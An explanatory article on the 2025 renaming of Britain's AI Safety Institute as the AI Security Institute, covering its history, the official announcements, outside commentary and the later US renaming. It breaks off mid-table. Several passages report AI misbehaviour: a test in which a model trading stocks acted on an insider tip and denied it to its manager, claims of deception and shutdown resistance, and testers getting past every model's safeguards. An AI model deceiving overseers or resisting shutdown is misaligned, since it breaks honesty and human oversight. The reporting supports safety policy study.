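# The February 2025 Renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute

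## The institute before the renaming, 2023 to early February 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their developers release them, and researches the harm such models could do. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the present name, which kept the initials, at the Munich Security Conference. It is less clear whether the institute's work changed, and the answer depends a good deal on what it had been doing in the previous fifteen months.

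### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose systems trained on very large data sets, like the ones behind ChatGPT. In June the government appointed a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

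When Hogarth started, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, as he recalled in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023). In September 2023 the government changed the body's name for the first time, to the Frontier AI Taskforce, to mark its concern with risks from the most advanced systems. Its new advisory board included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Security officials were therefore advising the body well over a year before "security" entered its name. The same report announced that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit,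 would join on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, the summit's second day, and Hogarth remained chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated the promise almost word for word and named the most extreme risk, humanity losing control of AI completely, which it also called the most unlikely.

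The new institute was a research directorate of DSIT, with no statutory basis and no power to make a company hand over a model. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government said in the paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for anyone's decision to release one. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

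The institute therefore depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. At Bletchley, nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that this pre-release testing had begun. By then the institute had 23 technical researchers. In *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that a year after the launch it had evaluated 16 models and was working with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Labour government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

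The institute has since left DSIT for reasons unconnected with the renaming. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, in July 2026 the government divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

### What "safety" and "security" meant

The UK government's founding paper for the institute defined both AI safety and AI security and included both in the institute's scope. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security, a much narrower term, meant protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might steal, damage or extract information from them.

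These definitions do not fit the two names neatly. Under them, a criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a poison is a safety problem, and so is a chatbot that gives worse advice to poor children. Security would cover the theft of the chatbot. But in ordinary political speech, "security" means protecting a country from hostile states, terrorists and criminals, which is much closer to what ministers meant in 2025. Reading the new name by the 2023 definitions would wrongly suggest that Kyle had announced the institute's work was being narrowed to protecting AI companies' servers.

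Sorting the work by type of harm is more useful. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave examples of three types in an early account of its testing.

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI's help. Working with Trail of Bits, a cyber-security firm, the institute asked a language model to invent a social media persona that could spread disinformation on a simulated network. The persona was highly convincing, and a user could have produced thousands more with little time and effort.

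Loss of control is harm from systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer oversee or stop. To study this risk, the institute's partner Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, set up a language model as a stock trader for a fictional company in trouble. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, then had a simulated colleague give it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently denied having received it when its simulated manager asked. This was one scenario in a toy environment, and the institute warned against drawing conclusions about how often models would behave this way in real use.

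Societal harm comes from ordinary use of AI, spread thinly over many people, and doesn't require a malicious user or a model acting against instructions. The institute used careers advice as an example. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and asked a language model to recommend a career as a friend would. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it mostly suggested becoming a historian.

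### How much work on societal harms?

This matters because later disputes over the renaming are about what, if anything, the institute gave up. It did work on societal harms before 2025, though less than the launch promises might suggest, and its published work on bias came early.

The AI Safety Institute designed the careers study to test for bias that could plausibly cost someone money, since careers differ in pay. Many earlier tests had measured whether a model's wording was skewed. The institute also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators, using the same prompts on a wider range of newer models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. For the prompt "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

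In February 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts, one of four areas of testing. The others were misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards (the measures that stop a model from answering dangerous requests). But the emphasis was already shifting toward psychological and epistemic effects, meaning how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. The institute said these would be a particular focus as it built on the bias studies.

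The best public example is the institute's March 2024 survey with the polling company Deltapoll, which asked 1,583 British adults how human-like a chatbot should be. The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports that 61% opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, while 19% thought it acceptable. Respondents also opposed people forming relationships with AI by 65% to 17%, even where this might relieve loneliness. The institute ran the survey so that researchers and policymakers would not decide alone what counts as "safe" behaviour, a question far removed from counter-terrorism.

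In May 2024, the institute published its first model test results alongside its fourth progress report. The results covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy, but not societal impacts.

The institute's stated priorities had shifted further by October 2024. The societal impacts entry in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* covers whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe and beneficial, but omits bias, which the founding paper had listed. The societal impacts team had also taken on the potential for AI to enable "criminal misuse and social destabilisation", so the institute was already looking at crime four months before ministers announced a team for it. Its general rule for choosing subjects was to favour critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, and areas such as national security where a government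 knows things that outsiders do not. Ilott and Leung wrote that November that the institute focused particularly on "the gravest of risks".

The institute addressed societal harms most broadly through its grants to outside researchers. Its £8.5 million Systemic Safety Grants programme funded research on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals and banks, rather than on the models alone. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, which opened the scheme in October 2024, listed deepfakes, misinformation, cyber-attacks and unexpected failures of AI systems as subjects. The first phase offered £4 million, far less than the £100 million with which the taskforce had started.

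The institute chose 20 of more than 300 applications to a scheme that dated from before the renaming. It published the list under its new name, the AI Security Institute, in *Strengthening AI resilience*. The successful applicants included the Alan Turing Institute, for work on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, and Queen Mary University of London, for a project on countering AI risks in the workplace. Another team would study how AI can work out where a photograph was taken and how that affects privacy. Bias and discrimination do not appear in any of the 20 titles.

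### The run-up: January and February 2025

Labour came to power in July 2024 wanting AI mainly for economic growth. When Kyle opened the grants scheme, he said that his focus was on speeding up adoption and that safety research would help by building public trust. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, put growth at the centre of policy. Its author was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's representatives for the Bletchley summit. Most of his 50 recommendations concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. He also recommended that the government continue to support the institute, but safety had become one item in a programme mainly about growth.

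Policy changed more sharply in Washington. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. Trump issued a new order three days later. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* links that order to the position JD Vance, the US Vice President, took in Paris on 11 February.

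The Paris meeting was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and its French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and not be used for censorship; and its growth should favour workers. He then complained about European rules on "so-called misinformation".

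Bias and misinformation were the two social harms Sunak had named in 2023, but Vance meant something else by them. The institute used "bias" for behaviour such as a model steering poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy, while Vance used it for political slant. He also treated official concern about misinformation as a threat to free speech. If the British government wanted to stay on good terms with the US administration, it would have had a reason to handle both words carefully, whatever its own researchers meant by them.

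The summit ended with the Paris declaration, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI with 60 signatories, including France, China and India (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They pledged to widen access to AI, make it "safe, secure and trustworthy", avoid concentrated markets and make the technology sustainable. They also commended the earlier summits' work on safety. Britain and the United States did not sign.

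Britain said that it agreed with much of the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber-security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this account nearly word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

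Britain's complaint about the declaration had some merit, though governments often sign statements that they find thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. A note at the head of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also weakens the British case a little, because it limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits. Britain had hosted the first of those and co-hosted the second. But plenty of civil misuse bears on national security, and the declaration has nothing specific on AI-assisted cyber-attacks or weapons.

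The US government gave no reasons for its refusal, so observers inferred them from the hostility to regulation in Vance's speech. On this reading, as the Law Gazette observed, the two governments had opposite motives for refusing, since Britain found the declaration too vague while the US disliked AI regulation in general.

Others suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, telling the BBC that the decision was about Britain's own national interest and "the balance between opportunity and security". UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left open the chance of working closely with American partners. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons noted that Britain's policies had hardly changed, since the government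 still promised binding rules for the most powerful models. They suggested that the refusal was perhaps more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy.

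## What was announced on 14 February 2025

News of the renaming broke on 13 February, two days after the Paris summit ended and a day before Kyle spoke in Munich. Axios (2025) reported it from unnamed sources, then added a statement in which Kyle called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress" and said the government was therefore "doubling down" on the most serious risks. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) quoted the same statement from an advance press release. The statement does not appear in the release the government published on 14 February, where Kyle described the changes more mildly as the "logical next step" in responsible AI development.

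The government explained the change in four official texts. The first two were that press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and the Munich speech, published online as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle followed these with a written statement to Parliament, recorded as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The texts share many sentences but differ on some important points.

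| Text | In scope | Out of scope | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release, 14 February | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech | The name; the criminal misuse team; work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory |
| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | The same, plus AI that undermines human control | Freedom of speech; deciding what counts as bias or discrimination | The same, plus an instruction to test models from any country, open or closed |
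| UK Parliament, written statement, 24 February | The same as the release, plus risks from "the models themselves" | The same as the speech; DSIT handles these issues elsewhere | The same as the speech |
| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The same as the written statement | Bias and freedom of speech; DSIT handles these issues elsewhere | The name, the team and the testing instruction; the defence work appears as already under way |

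### The new work

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which would research crime and security threats jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government immediately named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one subject for the team. It would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make them, in support of a law ministers had promised earlier that month to ban owning AI tools optimised for making such images. Kyle told the Munich audience that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for abuse material online, had seen reports of AI-generated material quadruple in a year. None of the four texts gives the team's size, budget or leader.

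The institute was already working on crime before the announcement. Its societal impacts team had taken on criminal misuse by October 2024, and the radio station LBC noted in its report on the announcement that crime and security were already part of the remit. The institute now gained a team devoted solely to criminal misuse, with the Home Office as a partner. The team's first subject was a slight departure from the institute's usual work. The institute had mostly tested the most capable general-purpose models, whereas a tool tuned to produce abuse images may be small, specialised and far less capable.

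The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology organisation. Kyle said in Munich that together they would assess the "dual-use" scientific capabilities of frontier AI, meaning those that could serve both civilian research and weapons programmes. The institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, in its work on cyber-attacks.

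It is unclear how much of this collaboration began in February 2025. The release described the work with the defence laboratory as still to come, but Kyle wrote in his letter to Onwurah that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory and would continue to work with partners across government. In the release, Hogarth, still the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community. An existing partnership fits the history better than a new one, since the director of GCHQ had sat on the taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

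Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models, open or closed, wherever they came from. (Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) This instruction appears in the other three texts but not in the release. He did not name a country, but Chinese models were the obvious ones to test alongside American ones. Early in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had recently startled the industry, as an example of sudden innovation. He later praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then added that all models needed scrutiny.

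The instruction was easier to carry out for open models, which the institute could download without asking anyone. The institute needed the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release, and Kyle had no power to instruct a foreign company.

Kyle also said the government could not discuss the results of this testing publicly but would share them with allies. The institute's founding paper had listed the public among those the institute would inform, and the institute had published results from its first model tests in May 2024. The speech does not make clear whether Kyle meant to stop publishing results or only to withhold the most sensitive findings. In the written statement, he repeated the promise to allies but omitted the remark about not discussing results publicly.

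None of the four texts mentions a law on testing models, which is a more surprising gap. Only days before the announcement, Kyle had confirmed that Labour would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements mandatory and had said he was confident that Trump would not object, according to a Times report quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In Munich he stressed instead that testing was not a barrier to market access or a "blocker to innovation". The two positions are compatible, because a law could require a company to submit a model for testing but let it release the model whatever the result. But the institute's own leaders had called statutory footing a critical step only three months earlier, and Kyle did not mention it when he relaunched the institute.

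### The agreement with Anthropic

The release also announced an agreement, largely unrelated to the institute, between Sovereign AI, a new government unit, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it on 13 February. Its text, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), already used the institute's new name, a day before Kyle announced it.

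The agreement's main aim was to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. The two sides also planned to look at scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. Anthropic would contribute its Economic Index, data on how people use Claude in different parts of the economy. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and it left future procurement decisions open. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it was also not exclusive, and that the government hoped for similar partnerships with other leading companies. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers.

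One clause did concern the institute, which was to continue its research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The document Kyle signed therefore covered both research into the dangers of Anthropic's models and the possible use of those models in public services. Sovereign AI made the deal, and a government that may come to rely on a model has good reason to want it tested, so the significance of this overlap is easy to exaggerate. But the institute depended on Anthropic's goodwill for early access, and it belonged to a department that now hoped to use Anthropic's products.

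### Did Kyle announce a change?

In the release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the government also called the day's news a "reset" and described the institute as "recast" and "revitalised". According to the opening paragraph, national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today".

By 24 February the government was presenting the renaming as continuity. In its written statement, it said security and protection from crime "will continue to be" a driving principle. According to the UK Parliament record, the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had "always" had. Hogarth had already said in the release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

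A fair amount of evidence supports Hogarth. Security officials had advised the body since 2023, and its first published test results left out societal impacts. A "focus" on security also leaves room for other work. But the institute did have other aims, as Sunak's promises at the launch and the societal impacts team show. Kyle's "always" is a reasonably good description of the institute's priorities in late 2024, but it doesn't fit the launch well.

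He also said in Munich that the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect such a body to do, and he told Onwurah much the same, but he cited no polling either time. His better evidence came from the institute's own tests. Models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and testers had got round the safeguards of every model they tried. These findings were a good argument for more work on misuse, but they had no bearing on whether the institute should also study bias.

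### Bias and freedom of speech

All four texts exclude bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. In the release and the letter, the institute "will not focus" on them, which sounds like a decision about the future. In the speech, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they are scientists and not politicians.

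The second version is narrower than it looks, because researchers can measure whether a model gives different careers advice to rich and poor teenagers, as the institute had done, without deciding what society should count as discrimination. A promise not to decide that would have left much more room for such studies than the release and the letter did.

Giving up freedom of speech did not change the institute's work, since it had never been one of the areas of testing. The closest was the experiment on disinformation, in which the researchers measured what a model could produce and did not propose removing anyone's posts. Ministers most likely mentioned freedom of speech because of Vance's complaints in Paris about censorship, though none of them said so.

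Meyer asked the government on 13 February who would study bias instead, but it had not replied by the time the article appeared. Kyle answered eleven days later, in the statement and the letter, by naming two DSIT programmes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical" solutions to bias and discrimination, meaning those that address how people and organisations use a system as well as its code. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, which involves checking that AI systems are trustworthy enough to use.

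The department was still working on bias, but neither programme, as Kyle described it, replaced what the institute could do. The institute had early access to the leading companies' models and could look for bias before millions of people used them. Kyle did not suggest that either programme would have such access or test frontier models. He also told Onwurah that his department was addressing "those matters" through such initiatives. Those matters included freedom of speech, but neither of his examples has any obvious connection with it.

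### Loss of control

The texts differ most on loss of control. The release lists only risks from what people do with AI. It does not mention systems that act against human intentions, the danger Sunak had placed at the extreme end of the institute's remit. Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". That was a reasonable inference from the release.

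Kyle began his speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but then said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He spoke of the first "glimmers" of AI agents that act on their own. He also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had to be avoided "at all costs". AGI usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual tasks.

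Kyle softened this for Parliament. Both the statement and the letter keep Bengio's warning and the remark that Britain cannot afford to ignore such risks, but omit AGI, the word "catastrophic" and any direct reference to losing control. A member of the Commons science committee who read only the letter would have learned that models might pose risks of their own, but not that Kyle thought the worst of these risks must be prevented at any cost.

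Hogarth made a second statement on this point, which Transformer quoted on 14 February without giving its origin. Hogarth said that bad actors were not the only threat to security, and that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Meyer had asked Hogarth about this, so the statement may have been a reply to questions from the press.

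The speech and Hogarth's words are good evidence that nobody in charge meant to drop work on loss of control. Its absence from the release looks like a choice about presentation. Fraud and child abuse are easier to explain to newspaper readers than AGI, and the government was presenting the change as part of a plan for economic growth.

### Other voices, and the website

Kyle and Hogarth did nearly all the explaining. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, were among the people best placed to say what the new name meant for research, but neither seems to have commented on it publicly. The institute kept older posts such as Irving's *Why I joined AISI* on its website, with a note giving the date of the name change. In May 2026 Irving published *Reflections on AISI*, a long and affectionate essay about the institute's work, in which he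 announced plans to leave. It does not mention the renaming. The change may have made little difference to him because his subject was loss of control. Officials also commonly keep quiet about ministers' decisions.

The institute's website also changed in ways that ministers did not announce. Politico compared the old and new wording, and Transformer quoted its findings. The institute had given "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models, and now gave "societal resilience". References to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" were gone. A reference to keeping the public "safe and secure" had replaced "public accountability" as a reason for the institute's tests.

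Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that these shifts matched themes in Vance's Paris speech, but the match is loose. Removing "unequal outcomes" would have pleased an administration hostile to such language. However, the institute used the word "safe" in one of its new phrases, whereas Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

The edits matter more as evidence against Kyle's claim that the work would not change. Research on a model's impact on society examines how the model affects people, including whether it treats some of them worse than others. Resilience is about how well society copes, which a researcher can study without finding fault with any particular model. The institute could have continued the same projects under the new headings, but it had rewritten its own stated reasons for testing models in the same week that the minister told the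 public the work was staying the same. The AI Security Institute still lists "societal resilience" among its research areas, describing it as how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

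## How outsiders read the change, and the American renaming that followed

Most outside comment on the renaming appeared within a day, some of it before Kyle had spoken in Munich. Meyer's article in Fortune went online at one minute past midnight on 14 February, London time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, wrote that Britain "will rename" the institute on Friday. The earliest commentators relied on the press release or news of it, and the release left out loss of control, which Kyle later stressed in his speech.

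### Bias and disinformation

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had questioned Britain's reasons for not signing the Paris declaration, also objected to the AI Security Institute's new remit. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He said the government risked neglecting a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute, and he could not tell whether anyone else would address them. He also warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, citing scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

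The release supports Birtwistle on the main point, although "will not focus on" is slightly less absolute than he suggested. Ten days later, Kyle answered his question about who would do the work by naming two DSIT programmes, neither of which had early access to frontier models. But the scandals are a weaker argument for keeping work on bias at the institute, because the best-known Dutch case involved a tax authority's own risk-scoring system for childcare benefits, whereas the institute tested general-purpose models made by AI companies. DSIT's work on AI assurance, which deals with the systems organisations use, is probably better suited to catching similar cases.

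Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checkers Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He told The Independent that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train their models, it would be leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. This is a reasonable worry about government policy, but it has little to do with the renaming. The institute had no power over training data before February 2025, and none of the four official texts mentions the subject.

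Some commentators also thought that the government had ruled out work on disinformation. The following week, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, incorrectly wrote that it had done so explicitly. The texts exclude bias and freedom of speech, but none contains the word "disinformation". Anyone who had just heard Vance describe rules on misinformation as censorship might well have taken "freedom of speech" as a polite way of referring to disinformation. Even so, the grants the institute later announced under its new name included one for research on disinformation.

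### Failures of the AI itself

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, worried less about bias than about accidents. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that people usually speak of safety when a thing might be faulty, as with aircraft or nuclear plants, and of security when they fear an attacker. All the harms on the British government's list had a clear perpetrator, someone who builds the weapon, commits the fraud or makes the images. The group argued that looking only at misuse was like worrying only about who was flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane was safe. A model could malfunction while helping to run a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market, with devastating results that nobody intended. The group added that AI had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

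The comparison is a good one, but Kyle proposed to look at more than the pilot. In Munich he included loss of human control in the institute's work, and when he warned about risks from the models themselves, he mentioned critical infrastructure, which is close to the group's example.

Meyer had drawn much the same conclusion from the release. When Fortune updated his article later on 14 February, it added Birtwistle's comments and corrected the spelling of his name, but kept the sentence about loss of control. Readers who relied on Fortune would have misunderstood what Kyle intended.

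The speech does not rule out a more modest worry, that the institute could keep a subject in its remit but give it less time. The only new team Kyle announced was for crime, and he promised no extra staff or money for work on loss of control. The official texts do not specify how the institute would divide its effort. They also do not clearly cover ordinary unreliability, such as a model misreading a sensor at a water plant. That error involves neither helping a criminal nor escaping human control, but it is the sort of fault that aircraft engineers spend their time on.

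### A return to catastrophic risk?

Shakeel Hashim, who writes the AI newsletter Transformer, called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks" in its 14 February issue, disagreeing with those who thought the institute was giving up on the largest dangers. He argued that in 2023 there had been overwhelming pressure to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety. He said combining them had made progress on safety harder, because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part they disliked. Hashim thought that bias was very important but politically hopeless for the moment, and that calling the rest of the work "security" might save it.

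The speech supports Hashim's description on loss of control, and weapons were on every version of the government's list. But the main additions in February 2025 were fraud and the making of abuse images, and neither is a catastrophic risk in his sense, however terrible the images are for the victims. His description fits the government's narrowing of the institute's work on social harms but not the widening of its work on crime. "Refocus" also suggests too sharp a change, since the institute's leaders were already emphasising "the gravest of risks" in November 2024.

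Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, made much the same point as Hashim. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the rebranding achieved little because the institute had always concentrated mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti and Hashim wanted very different things from the institute, but they agreed on what it had mostly been doing. Their agreement lends some support to Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start, at least as a description of its later work.

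### Was it meant to please Washington?

Hashim approved of the change but said readers should see it primarily as Britain "attempting to suck up to Trump". Meyer wrote that the revised mission appeared to be part of a new strategy of falling into "lockstep" with the US President, and cited Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration.

Vance's speech in Paris probably came too late to have caused the renaming, even though news of the change broke only two days afterwards. By 13 February the government had a new name, a team arranged with the Home Office and a signed agreement with Anthropic that used the name. Civil servants rarely arrange all of that in two days. If Washington did prompt the change, the more likely cause was Trump's election in November, which had given ministers three months to think about what sort of institute the new administration would work with.

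Evidence of motive is much weaker. Nobody involved has publicly given relations with the United States as a reason, either in the official texts or elsewhere. The best clue is still the promise to stay away from freedom of speech, but a press officer could have quickly added that after Vance's speech.

There is also evidence against the theory. Bias had dropped out of the institute's stated priorities by October 2024, before the American election, and Hashim himself wrote that the move away from combining ethics with safety predated Trump. Just before the announcement, Kyle was still promising a law to make leading AI companies, most of them American, submit their models for testing. He also told an international audience that losing control of AI would be catastrophic, which a minister whose only aim was to please Vance would hardly have done. The wish to get on with Washington probably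 explains some of the wording and timing, but much less of the research programme.

### Defence, adoption and the name

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was the only one of these commentators to focus on the Ministry of Defence. She took the partnership with its science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, soon after several large AI companies had announced similar plans. She wrote that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating such problems, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give military systems a "clean chit" before they were ready.

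Kyle described a different task, the assessment of dual-use scientific capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making a chemical weapon. This meant finding out whether a model could help an enemy, and none of the texts gave the institute the job of finding out whether a British commander could rely on one. But the UK government release was vaguer and referred only to assessing "the risks posed by frontier AI", so Khlaaf's reading was possible. The institute had also said at its founding that it would not declare any system safe, though others could still cite its tests as if it had.

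Khlaaf had a stronger case when she said that evaluation of military AI must be independent and insulated from industry partnerships. The institute relied on companies' goodwill for early access to their models, and the government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same release as the renaming. Kyle then said that the institute would share the results of its tests on models from around the world with allies but not with the public. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out if the institute's scrutiny were superficial.

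Bhatti proposed turning the institute into an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for good practice in using AI. She argued that the Paris summit had cast doubt on the institute's relevance because China, France and the United States were now more interested in adoption. Kyle also wanted adoption, but he thought testing would encourage it because businesses would use only technology they could trust. He offered no evidence for that in the speech. Still, Britain already had an AI Opportunities Action Plan and a new unit making deals with AI companies, and an institute that both promoted and tested models would have had a conflict of interest.

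Others cared less about the institute's name. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson thought that safety and security were closely linked. Two weeks later, security specialists made a similar point in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises ethical hacking, noted that Britain appeared to be continuing some of its safety work, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material. But Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, said that everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

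### The American institute loses its "safety"

Hashim also predicted that others would soon follow Britain, and that people would hear much less about "AI safety" and much more about "AI security". The obvious candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at the Bletchley summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. MacKenzie pointed out that in late 2024, before the British acted, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

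For a while it was unclear whether the American institute would survive. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to Meyer, the cuts targeted staff on probation, usually those in their first year, who made up most of the young institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Meyer thought the institute "effectively done for", and Carson called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". The intentions of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, were less clear. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's work on AI and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards, like the American approach to cyber-security.

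The institute survived, and the first reported version of its new name kept the word "safety". In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. But when Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, he called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

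Lutnick's explanation was almost the reverse of Kyle's. Kyle had justified the institute's work on national security grounds. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet most of the duties the statement lists for CAISI are national security work.

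| | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
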